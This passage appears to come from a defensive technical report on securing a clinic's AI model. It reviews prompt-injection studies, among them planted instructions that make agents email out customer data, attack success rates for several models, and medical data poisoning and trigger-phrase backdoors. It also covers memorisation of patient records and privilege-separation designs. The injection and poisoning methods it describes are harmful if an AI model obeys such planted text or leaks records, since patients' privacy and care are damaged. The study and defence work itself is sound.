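The last column counts only answers that the injection flipped, so it is lower than the share of cancers missed. Against GPT-4o and Reka Core, text too faint or too small for a person to notice worked about as well as large, clear text. Faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models.

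Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates are not a reliable guide to products on sale today. This type of attack, an attack within the task, is still relevant. It changes only the model's answer, so it needs no tools or access to other records. Even without an attack, these models missed between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers (first column), so a doctor who noticed a manipulated answer could reasonably have taken it for an ordinary mistake.

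The clinic assistant reads scanned letters, though not medical scans. The software that turns a letter into text might pick up print too faint for staff to see.

### What a banking agent gave away

None of these medical studies tested whether an injection could make an agent send patient data to an outsider. The closest evidence here comes from a simulated bank. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. Six models carried out 16 banking tasks, such as handling transactions and summarising statements. The data they read contained planted instructions to email the customer's details to the attacker.

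Attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on most models and 40% of the time on Llama 4. Success depended heavily on what the attacker requested in the planted text. Five of the six models never complied when the attacker requested only the password. When the attacker requested details such as the account balance and address but not the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time. When the attacker requested both, models often gave the balance and address while explaining that sharing a password would be a security risk. Four of the six models leaked the password at least occasionally when the attacker requested it along with two other details.

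Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training explains why the models protected passwords. If so, a clinic needs to know whether a model treats an HIV result more like a password or more like a home address, and a banking test cannot show this. It would be unwise to assume that the model will protect the result like a password. Health information also turns up in text that does not look sensitive, such as a message that mentions an appointment at a fertility clinic but contains no diagnosis.

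Across a larger set of 48 tasks, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time on average. It worked best when the user's own task resembled the theft, such as when it involved extracting data. Much of a clinic's correspondence involves extracting data. If a doctor asks the assistant to pull a patient's last three blood results and draft a message to a cardiologist, a planted instruction only has to change the recipient or add a few more results.

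### Manipulation during training

An attacker can also act before the clinic uses the model, by planting false material in its training text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* with The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. When they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in every 100,000, with medical misinformation, the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. An attacker would not need to break into anything to try this, because language models depend on unverified text scraped from the internet, as NYU Langone explains in its account of the study.

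Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share of the training set. Even a share of one in 100,000 amounts to ten million tokens in a training set of a trillion. They reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a medical AI system, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, however large the training set. In a set of a million images, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.025%. If they are right, developers cannot protect a model by diluting bad data with more good data. The roughly 250 documents in the research that Shostack cites fit the same pattern.

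The paper provides weaker evidence about how such an attack would unfold in a hospital. Its eight attack scenarios are hypothetical, and its detection time of 6 to 12 months is an estimate.

Yang and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller, more specific set of examples) and raised the percentage of poisoned examples step by step. The models gave harmful advice more often as that percentage rose. For unnecessary CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. But the number of poisoned examples rose along with the percentage, so this experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

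The attackers' goals may also explain the difference. Yang and colleagues wanted to change the model's advice for patients in general, and every clean example in the training set works against that change. Many poisoning attacks teach the model to misbehave only when a rare trigger phrase appears. Clean examples hardly ever contain the phrase, so adding more of them would do little to weaken the attack.

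Goh and colleagues noted that benchmark scores can fail to reveal such tampering. Yang and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to recommend dangerous drug combinations and another on clean data. The first scored 80.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 80.8% for the second.

A clinic that rents a model can't inspect its training data and has to rely on the supplier. It has more control over fine-tuning. If it fine-tuned the assistant on its own correspondence, the training data would include letters from every stranger who had written to it. A few hundred documents would be a small share of the post at a clinic with 40,000 patients.

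### Injection rates for current models

Most published figures for recent models come from Anthropic, directly or through the press. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, has about nine pages on prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers both injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in two pages at most. Page count is a crude measure of quality, but an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the test setting and the number of attempts, which take space to report.

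The main outside tester is the security firm Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to hijack leading models. It worked with model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies to turn attacks from these competitions into a benchmark of 37 scenarios.

The Decoder, a news site, reported Gray Swan results for successive Claude models in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

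| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Same | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Same | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 writing code, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
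| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Only the last two rows can be compared directly between models, because the others differ in the setting or the number of attempts. Still, the improvement is large. Attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.5 on a single attempt than against Opus 5 after 15, although Gray Swan may have used different scenarios for the two. In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

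The figures for Google and OpenAI are older. On the same test used for Opus 4.5, The Decoder reported success rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Both companies have since released newer models, so a clinic should not choose a supplier now based on these figures from late 2025.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every injection test and was the company's most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. These results include a fallback to the older Opus 4.8, which may answer when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. A customer paying for Fable 5.1 therefore sometimes gets the model with the 5.5% rate. Anthropic also found that the model underlying Fable 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This matters for an assistant that reads incoming post, because a letter may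 claim that the practice manager has already approved something.

Models change faster than clinics' contracts, so a clinic should look up the injection success rates for the exact version it uses, and check again whenever the supplier changes it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, for example, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a system card that again covers injection in agents. Many clinics will not be using a leading model. Lee and colleagues chose lightweight models because health services with little money commonly use them, and those clinics cannot infer their own risk from a low rate for Opus 5.

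### Why a 2% rate still justifies assuming manipulation

Clinics employ receptionists who might well fall for a convincing fake letter more than 2% of the time, so it is fair to ask why a model with this record needs to be treated as untrusted.

A letter that manipulates a model at one clinic can also work at every other clinic that uses the same model, whereas a letter that fools one receptionist may not fool the next. Anthropic describes an attacker who emails a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises the email. An attacker can also test the letter on a rented copy of the model and send it only once it works.

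A success rate is an average over the scenarios in a test, some of which are much harder to attack than others. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 100 attempts, but only 63% did. Attacks must therefore have almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Attackers do not pick their methods at random, so one who finds a weak scenario will keep using it.

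Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The sample is not random, because the testers could only include attacks that somebody had already thought of.

The most important reason for a clinic is that the Gray Swan scenarios test for irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making payments. A summary that describes a suspected cancer as routine isn't such an action. The studies that did measure corrupted medical answers found much higher rates, but they tested older models and often assumed a more powerful attacker. To find out how vulnerable current models are, researchers would need to hide instructions and false evidence in realistic referral letters, allow many attempts, and count how often the summary changes in a way that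 could harm the patient.

Until someone does that, the published rates are useful for choosing between models. All else being equal, a clinic should prefer a model that fails 2% of the time to one that fails 5.5% of the time, but it should give either one the same restricted access to records and tools.

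## How much of the patient record should the model be able to reach?

When the clinic assistant drafts a reply to a patient, it needs that patient's chart and nobody else's. The record system should therefore release data only if the signed-in staff member is allowed to see it and it belongs to the patient whose chart, message or letter is open. Ordinary program code checks both conditions, using facts the model cannot change.

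The code needs to check both the user's access rights and which patient's chart is open. Any patient might turn up on any day, so many clinics let a doctor open every chart. If the assistant had all of the doctor's rights, an instruction planted in one letter could make it read all 40,000 records. If the code checked only which patient's chart was open, a receptionist could use the assistant to read psychiatric notes that the record system hides from receptionists.

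Developers can bypass both checks by giving the application a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person and often has access to everything. This makes the first version quick to build, but the application, like Hardy's compiler, can then use its own access to do things for users that they aren't permitted to do themselves.

### Scopes and the patient in context

Record systems from large vendors such as Epic and Oracle Health support FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. A companion standard, SMART on FHIR, controls what an outside app may request. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the specification from the standards body that maintains FHIR, expresses each permission as a scope. For example, the scope patient/Observation.rs lets an app read and search one patient's observations, which include blood results and blood pressures. The prefix sets how far the permission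 reaches:

- patient/ covers the single patient in context.
- user/ covers everything the signed-in person can open.
- system/ covers whatever the record system has configured for the program, with no person involved.

When a doctor launches the assistant from Margaret Hughes's chart, the record system sends the app her patient number and an access token, a string of characters that the app attaches to every request. The server checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the data requested. If the token has only patient/ scopes, a request for anybody else's chart fails, so a planted instruction cannot make the assistant retrieve other patients' records.

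One extra scope can undo this, because an app gets the combined access of all its scopes. HL7 lists user/Patient.rs as the scope that lets an app offer a choice of patients, but it would also let the assistant list the personal details of every patient whose record the doctor can access. Staff should therefore choose the patient in the record system instead. Wildcards are also risky, because a scope such as patient/*.rs covers every type of data the server holds now and any it adds later, such as genetic results.

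This protection means doctors have to open a chart before they ask anything and relaunch the assistant for each new patient. They also can't ask it which of their diabetic patients have missed a blood test, so the clinic needs a fixed report for that, run by ordinary code.

Restricting the model's access also creates a more dangerous problem, because withheld data can look like data that doesn't exist. HL7 warns that a search can succeed even though the server has left out results that the user may not see. If the missing results are allergies, the model may write "no known allergies". The orchestrator can list on each draft the categories of data it had no permission to search, but not the individual entries that the server withheld. Clinicians should therefore never read an absence in the assistant's summary as a negative finding.

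### Taking the patient identifier from the session

If an app holds a token that covers more than one patient, or keeps its own copy of the data, the orchestrator has to restrict each request itself. In *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a test of how well agents answer questions from health records, the model writes queries such as Observation?patient=XXX and supplies the patient number. That is harmless in a test, but in a clinic a planted instruction could expose another patient's data just by getting the model to change the number.

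The remedy is to remove the patient identifier from the tool call. The model requests blood results since March, and the orchestrator adds the patient number from the signed-in session. An attacker then has no patient field to change, and the assistant can't mistakenly fetch results for another patient with the same name. *PhysicianBench* (2026), another test of agents, isolates patients more thoroughly by giving each task its own server, loaded with the relevant patient's record.

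The conversation can also carry data from one patient to the next. If a doctor asks about Hughes and then opens another chart in the same conversation, Hughes's results are still in the model's input, where the record system's rules don't apply. Goh and colleagues recommend separate session memory for each signed-in user. That suits a chatbot for patients, but one doctor may see thirty patients in a day, so the clinic assistant has to start a new conversation whenever the chart changes. The doctor then loses the context of the earlier discussion.

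Limiting the model to one patient's record still leaves a gap when it handles letters, because the sender decides which patient a letter is about. Someone who forges a referral for a particular patient can get the assistant to open that patient's chart. The orchestrator should therefore take the reply address from the clinic's own directory of practices and never from the letter.

### Filters in the database and the search index

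The database can also enforce the single-patient rule, in case the orchestrator has a bug or the model writes its own SQL. Row-level security adds a condition to every query so that it returns only rows with the current patient's number. Column permissions hide fields, such as home addresses, from an account that never needs them.

In the PostgreSQL database, administrator accounts bypass row rules, and the account that owns the table does too by default. The assistant therefore needs an account that is neither an administrator nor the table's owner. The code also has to keep the current patient's number where SQL written by the model cannot overwrite it. Clinicians notice these rules mainly when one is set wrongly and hides data they need.

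Retrieval needs the same restriction, and the orchestrator should apply it before searching. Suppose a search for chest pain returns the ten closest passages from all 40,000 charts. A filter that runs afterwards may discard all ten, leaving the doctor with nothing even though the right chart contains a relevant letter. If the filter runs first, every result comes from the right chart. Filtering first also keeps text planted in one patient's letter out of other patients' drafts, even if the text is worded to match almost any search. However, a doctor treating a newborn will have to open the mother's chart separately to see her pregnancy notes.

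### Tokens that expire and caps on charts

An access token works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. HL7 recommends a lifetime of no more than one hour. In *User Session Token ExpirationTime* (2020), a developer discussion on FHIR Chat, a participant reported lifetimes of 30 minutes at the insurer Anthem and ten hours at CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. For connections between servers, an HL7 change request quotes guidance that a token should last no more than 300 seconds.

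The orchestrator should hold the token and never place it in the model's input, where an injection could extract it. HL7 also notes that a record can contain a reference to data on another server, and that an app that follows the reference automatically may send its token to that server.

Doctors would resent signing in every hour, so the record system can issue a refresh token, which the app exchanges for a new access token. The exchange cannot add permissions. SMART Health IT's *Best Practices in Authorization for SMART on FHIR EHRs* recommends that, by default, refresh tokens work only while the user is online. HL7 advises cancelling an app's authorization if a refresh token is used twice, because reuse could indicate theft. It also suggests reminding users which apps have offline access, but notes that people ignore reminders if they get too many.

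Token expiry does little against an injection during a live session. At ten requests a second, a program with a service account could copy 36,000 charts before a one-hour token ran out. A cap on the number of different charts the assistant can open would slow the copying. If the cap were 20 charts an hour for each member of staff, copying all 40,000 through one login would take 2,000 hours, or 83 days without a break.

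Goh and colleagues recommend limiting requests from each internet address, mainly to prevent overload. Staff at one clinic may share an address, so a cap meant to protect records should instead count the charts opened for each signed-in person. This cap will interrupt legitimate work on busy days, for example when a doctor is working through sixty test results for an absent colleague. It should apply only to the assistant, so that the doctor can still open the remaining charts directly.

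### What a hundred attempts would cost

Suppose an attacker sends 100 letters, each with an independent 5% chance of making the assistant leak whatever it can reach. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A hundred attempts with a 5% chance of success each give five successes on average. With single-patient access, each success exposes one record, so the expected number of exposed records is about five. With a service account, one success can expose all 40,000 records, and at least one success is almost certain, so the expected number is about 39,800.

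This calculation assumes that each letter concerns a different patient, that the restrictions work as designed, and that nobody notices and stops the attack. It also assumes that a successful attack using the service account exposes everything, although a cap on the number of charts would reduce that.

The results for Opus 4.5 cast doubt on the assumption that each letter succeeds or fails independently, but this assumption affects the expected loss only for the service account. At the other extreme, the attacker has one trick with a 5% chance of working on this model, and it works either in every letter or in none. The expected loss with the service account then falls to 2,000 records. With single-patient access it is still five, because a 5% chance of losing 100 records also averages five.

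By the same arithmetic, narrowing access can reduce the expected loss more than buying a better model. If a new model cut the success rate of each letter to 0.1%, fifty times lower, the service account would still have an expected loss of about 3,800 records, far more than the old model with single-patient access. But these averages treat all records as equal, so they don't measure the harm to a patient whose former partner wanted only that patient's chart.

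### The minimum-necessary rule and Anderson's warning

US law favours narrow access. The HIPAA Privacy Rule requires clinics to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient data they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose. A clinic must identify which of its staff need access, to which categories of data and under what conditions. It may not use a whole medical record unless it can justify needing all of it.

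The "minimum necessary" rule does not apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives patient information for treatment. A doctor can therefore send a full history to a cardiologist without judging whether each page is needed. A company that hosts a language model is not a healthcare provider, so a clinic should not count on this exception when it decides what to put in a prompt. HL7 also tells apps to request the "minimum necessary" scopes, but this is technical advice about categories and duration of access, and an app can follow it and still break the law.

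The length of patient records is another reason to limit the model's access. In FHIR-AgentBench, a full record averaged about 3 million tokens in its raw format, too long for even the larger models' inputs. Developers have to select from the chart anyway, so they can choose the parts the task needs.

In 1996, when the National Health Service was planning a network to connect its computers, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson wrote *A Security Policy Model for Clinical Information Systems* for the British Medical Association. The policy gives each record a list of the people who may read it. It also calls for effective measures against aggregation, which puts many people's health information within one person's reach. Aggregation deserves special treatment because the risk of improper disclosure grows with the value of the information and the number of people who can get at it, and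 aggregation increases both.

Under Anderson's policy, a clinic must give patients special notice before adding to their access lists anyone who already has access to a large number of records. A service account for the assistant would be on all 40,000 lists, so every patient would get this notice. Few clinics would follow the rule literally today, but it is a useful test of a design. If the clinic would be embarrassed to send the notice, it should give the assistant less access.

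### Removing identifiers before the model reads the text

The orchestrator can also replace names, addresses and record numbers with placeholders before it sends text to the model, and restore them in the finished draft. The table that matches placeholders to people stays outside the model. If the model's draft or the supplier's logs leak, a reader learns that somebody has HIV but may not learn who.

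Removing identifiers protects confidentiality if other controls fail, but it can't replace them. Detection tools miss some identifiers, and a patient's job, village and family history may together identify them without a name. An attacker who forged a letter about a known patient already knows whose chart is open. Removing identifiers can also remove information clinicians need. Exact dates and ages are identifying, but a doctor adjusting a child's dose needs the age, and one reading a series of blood results needs to know how far apart they are. The orchestrator can keep the intervals and drop the calendar dates, but this requires more code and creates more ways to make a mistake.

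### Permissions inside the model

All the restrictions so far keep data away from the model. But a letter sometimes contains both permitted and restricted information. For example, a receptionist may need the appointment date from a letter that also describes a psychiatric admission. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried in *PERMIT* to make the model itself withhold information the reader is not allowed to see.

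They gave a model the same question and documents with and without a statement of the user's permissions, and recorded how the statement changed its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text partway through processing. Most of the change lay along a few directions. In one model, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions and adjusts the hidden state along them during generation:

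h′ = h + α Rᵀ(z̃ − z), where z = Rh

Here h is the original hidden state, R selects the permission-related directions, and z is the state's position along them. PERMIT replaces z with z̃, a version learned for the user's permission level, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The rest of the model stays unchanged.

Sun and colleagues tested this on MedicalSys, a collection of about 16,000 documents for four roles in a healthcare organisation, including medical practitioners and accountants. They gave each role four permission levels and counted how often answers revealed restricted information.

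| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B under prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% | not reported |
| Rules written in the system prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 14.0% |
| PERMIT, best version | 0.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

PERMIT clearly beats written rules, and on Llama its answers were about as accurate. But the injections were fairly simple, telling the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator. Even at a 1% leakage rate, the chance of a leak grows with repeated attempts, whereas a record that the orchestrator never fetched can't leak from the model's input.

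Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control. PERMIT relies on outside code to supply the user's permission level correctly, and it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a clinic that rents a model normally doesn't have. For the receptionist, a simpler solution is to have the booking system supply the appointment date so that the letter never enters the prompt.

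### Why a fine-tuned model is another copy of the records

Restrictions on the database are much less effective if the clinic trains a model on the same records. Training stores information from the records in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The database's limits on who can read each row or column don't apply to the weights, so anyone who can use the model can try to extract the information.

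Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale. This raised one model's rate of correct first-choice diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%. But when they prompted that model with parts of its training records, its 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 identifiers that matched the source notes, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. Stopping the training early would not have been a simple fix, because in a second model memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh.

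That test is less alarming because an attacker would need part of a note to repeat it. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) asked what someone with less information could learn. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, each with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and then prompted it with different amounts of information about a patient.

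Prompting the model with demographic facts such as age, occupation and marital status revealed almost nothing. When the prompt gave the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, 95.9% of outputs contained passages copied word for word from the patient's notes. A relative could find most of those identifying details in an appointment reminder. The outputs also distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who had not, with a score of 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For HIV the score was 0.82. Scores were much lower for matched patients whose notes were not in the training data, so the model was not just guessing from age and sex.

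These scores cover only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which for abortion and HIV were about a third of all outputs on average. Copied text also doesn't always disclose patient information, since 36% of it was standard wording such as lists of normal findings. Ronaghi and colleagues tested only one model, which had not yet had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they don't claim that other models leak at the same rate.

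In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) found far less leakage. Their model learned from coded events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, in the records of 228,508 patients. They prompted it with the start of a patient's history, just long enough to be unique, and checked whether it produced a depression diagnosis. At its best stage of training, it did so in 16.4% of continuations for patients with depression in the training data and 16.8% for similar patients who were not in that data. The model had apparently learned general patterns across patients rather than memorised these patients' diagnoses.

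They then attached a random label, A or B, to each patient's record. A model can't predict a random label from medical knowledge, so it can recover the label only if it has memorized the individual patient. The full model barely beat chance, scoring 0.549 on the same scale, but a model that they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered the labels almost perfectly.

The two 2026 studies differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. Ronaghi and colleagues used free text with names and a model about 180 times larger than the other study's. A clinic that fine-tuned a standard language model on its letters would be much closer to their set-up than to the other study's, which leaked little.

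Removing identifiers first would only partly help. Li and colleagues manually reviewed 200 outputs and found 30 identifiers that their detection tool had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use. Training only on tasks whose answers contain no names is not a safeguard either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines models that can memorise identifiers appearing only in their training inputs, such as a record to be classified.

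Anderson's policy allows information derived from one record to go into another only if everyone who can read the second may also read the first. Applied to a fine-tuned model, this rule would restrict its use to people entitled to read every record in the training data. The clinic assistant should instead use a model that was not fine-tuned on patient records and retrieve the chart it needs, so that the record system can check every request.

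### How ChatGPT Health separated health data, and what changed

OpenAI's consumer product shows how hard it is to keep health data separate once people find the separation inconvenient. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) described a dedicated space inside ChatGPT with its own stored conversations, files and memories. Information could flow into it from ordinary chats, but health information could not flow out. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, outside apps could not reach health chats or files unless the user enabled them. If the separation worked, a malicious web page opened in an ordinary chat could not have exposed the user's blood results.

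In July, OpenAI replaced this design. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that among people with access to the separate space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. ChatGPT can now use connected medical records in any conversation, with the user's permission. At launch, it asked before each use by default. In late November, OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* listed "Allow low-risk actions" as the default. This option comes after "Allow read actions" in the menu, which suggests that ChatGPT can now read connected data without asking each time.

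OpenAI has also narrowed its promise about training. In July, it said it would not train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's settings. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still excludes synced records from training, but now lets OpenAI use conversations that refer to them to improve models, depending on the user's settings.

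Some separation remains. Chats from the earlier version stay in a project whose memories do not carry over to other conversations, and users can create similar projects. Before ChatGPT shares health information through another connected service, additional safeguards check that the sharing matches the user's request. OpenAI tests these safeguards with simulated attacks but gives no success rates. The recipe conversation can now have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so more depends on the safeguards than in January.

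ChatGPT Health is not a substitute for a clinic's own system. Health data that people give to a consumer chatbot falls outside HIPAA, as a privacy lawyer explained to Axios in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). OpenAI does not offer the contract that a clinic would need under HIPAA to use ChatGPT Health, and directs clinics to separate versions of ChatGPT. Clinic staff dislike extra steps as much as OpenAI's users do. If relaunching the assistant for each patient takes half a minute, some of them will paste the chart into whatever chatbot is already open, so the clinic should make switching patients fast before it enforces a relaunch for each one.

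## How can the work be divided so that injected text cannot direct it?

Even if the assistant can access only Margaret Hughes's chart, an instruction planted in her referral letter could make it copy her psychiatric history into an outgoing message or cancel her appointment. To prevent this, developers can split the assistant in two, so that only the part that never reads the letter can take actions such as sending messages or cancelling appointments.

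Operating systems used this kind of split, called privilege separation, long before language models. Many system services need special privileges, and a programming error in one can give an attacker control of the whole computer. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, proposed running parts of a program at different levels of privilege. A small parent process keeps the special privileges. Child processes handle the rest and must send the parent a request through a narrow interface for any privileged operation.

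OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, adopted the design. The design blocked attacks on flaws in earlier versions, including some that nobody knew about when the developers split the program, because an attacker who took over a child process gained little power.

### Two models with ordinary code between them

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applies the same idea to language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The orchestrator passes work between them.

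The orchestrator stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as $SUMMARY and shows the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then write "show $SUMMARY to the doctor", and the orchestrator fills in the text when it carries out the step, so a sentence planted in the summary never enters the input of the model that can act.

This protects the choice of actions but not their contents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a second email, but it can change the body of the one the user requested. If the assistant also takes the recipient's address from untrusted text, the attacker can choose the recipient too.

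### Tracing one referral letter

Suppose the letter about Hughes contains a hidden instruction to send her records to an outside email address. A clinician opens the letter and asks the assistant to book a suitable appointment and draft an acknowledgement. The privileged model, acting as planner, sees this request and the list of tools, but not the letter. It writes a plan:

```
letter = read_open_letter()
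fields = quarantined_model(letter, return = specialty, urgency, date)
slot   = find_slot(fields.specialty, fields.urgency)
book(current_patient, slot)
body   = fill_template("acknowledgement", fields.date, slot)
draft_message(to = referrer_from_directory, body)
```

As before, the orchestrator supplies the patient number and the reply address. The quarantined model now reads the letter, including the hidden line, and may well be fooled. But it has no tool for sending anything, and its answer must fit a fixed form:

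| Field | Values the orchestrator accepts |
|---|---|
| Specialty | One entry from the clinic's list of specialties |
| Urgency | Routine, soon or urgent |
| Date of the letter | Three whole numbers, for day, month and year |

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* restricts the quarantined model to returning whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. An email address does not fit any of these types. The model can return several values at once, but the developer caps the length of any list it returns, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message. Model suppliers' structured-output features enforce the format.

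A less careful developer might have written a plan that sends a summary of the chart to whatever address the letter gives. The quarantined model would then return the attacker's address, and a policy check would have to block the message.

### How labels spread and what the check compares

For that check, the orchestrator needs a record of where each value came from. Information-flow control provides one by labelling data and keeping the labels attached as software combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES that has this control built in.

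Each value has an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. If the software derives a value z from x₁ to xₙ, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

Here ℓ is a label, and ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as every input label. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ali, Beth and Carol may read one document and Beth, Carol and Dan may read another, only Beth and Carol may read a summary of both.

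A model's output gets the join of the labels on everything in its input, because the software cannot reliably determine which parts the model used. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the check compactly. A call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ may go ahead if

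ℓ(f) ⊑ π(f) and ℓ(aᵢ) ⊑ π(aᵢ) for every i

where π is the most restrictive label that the policy accepts in that position, and ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". A position that requires T therefore rejects U. In the careless plan, the labels would be:

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient number | Signed-in session | Trusted | Clinic staff, Hughes |
| Letter | Referring practice | Untrusted | Clinic staff, the practice |
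| Specialty, urgency, date | Quarantined model, from the letter | Untrusted | Clinic staff, the practice |
| Reply address | Quarantined model, from the letter | Untrusted | Clinic staff, the practice |
| Chart | Record system | Untrusted, because it includes outsiders' letters | Clinic staff, Hughes |
| Message using the letter and chart | Quarantined model | Untrusted | Clinic staff |

The message fails the check because the policy requires a trusted recipient and the address is untrusted. It also fails because the owner of the address is not one of the message's permitted readers. The orchestrator blocks it even if no model detected the attack.

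The last row also shows a drawback of these labels. A legitimate reply to the practice would fail too if it drew on the chart, until a staff member approved the reply or the clinic added the practice to the chart's readers.

Booking an appointment needs an exception, because the slot depends on the untrusted urgency field. FIDES can add a value's type to its label and rank types by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false value can carry less than a choice from a list, which can carry less than free text. The booking rule can then accept an untrusted choice from a short list but reject untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the tasks did not need it, so their results give little evidence of how well it works.

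FIDES hides a tool's result from the planner only if showing it would make the planner's label more restrictive. The planner can still read hidden text, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, is stricter. According to Willison, it turns the user's command into steps in a Python-like language and checks the inputs and outputs of each step. Its "capabilities" are tags that record where a value came from and who may receive it, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to a file. Kolluri and colleagues note that a CaMeL plan cannot change in response to tool results.

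Labels also do not track information that the agent's choices reveal. If the assistant books a slot at an HIV clinic, anyone who can see the appointment book learns something about the patient, even though the assistant has sent no text from the chart. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything confidential.

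### The false urgency value

Suppose the hidden line is meant to delay Hughes's care. The letter describes a suspected cancer, but the quarantined model returns "routine". Because that is a permitted value, the booking rule accepts it, and the assistant books an appointment eleven weeks away with every control working as designed.

A choice among three values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. That is far too little to leak a patient's chart or issue a new command, but a wrong choice could still delay a cancer diagnosis. The type-directed paper acknowledges that its method does not prevent injected text from deceiving the model into a wrong choice.

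Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that attackers can often get the same result without an injection. For example, someone who wants an assistant to treat a file as an invoice can send an invoice. A malicious referrer could likewise write "routine" openly. A hidden line is worse in one respect, because the letter still looks alarming to a clinician while the model classifies it as routine. In the threat table, a clinician therefore reads the original before deciding. Any further protection has to come from checks on the clinical content.

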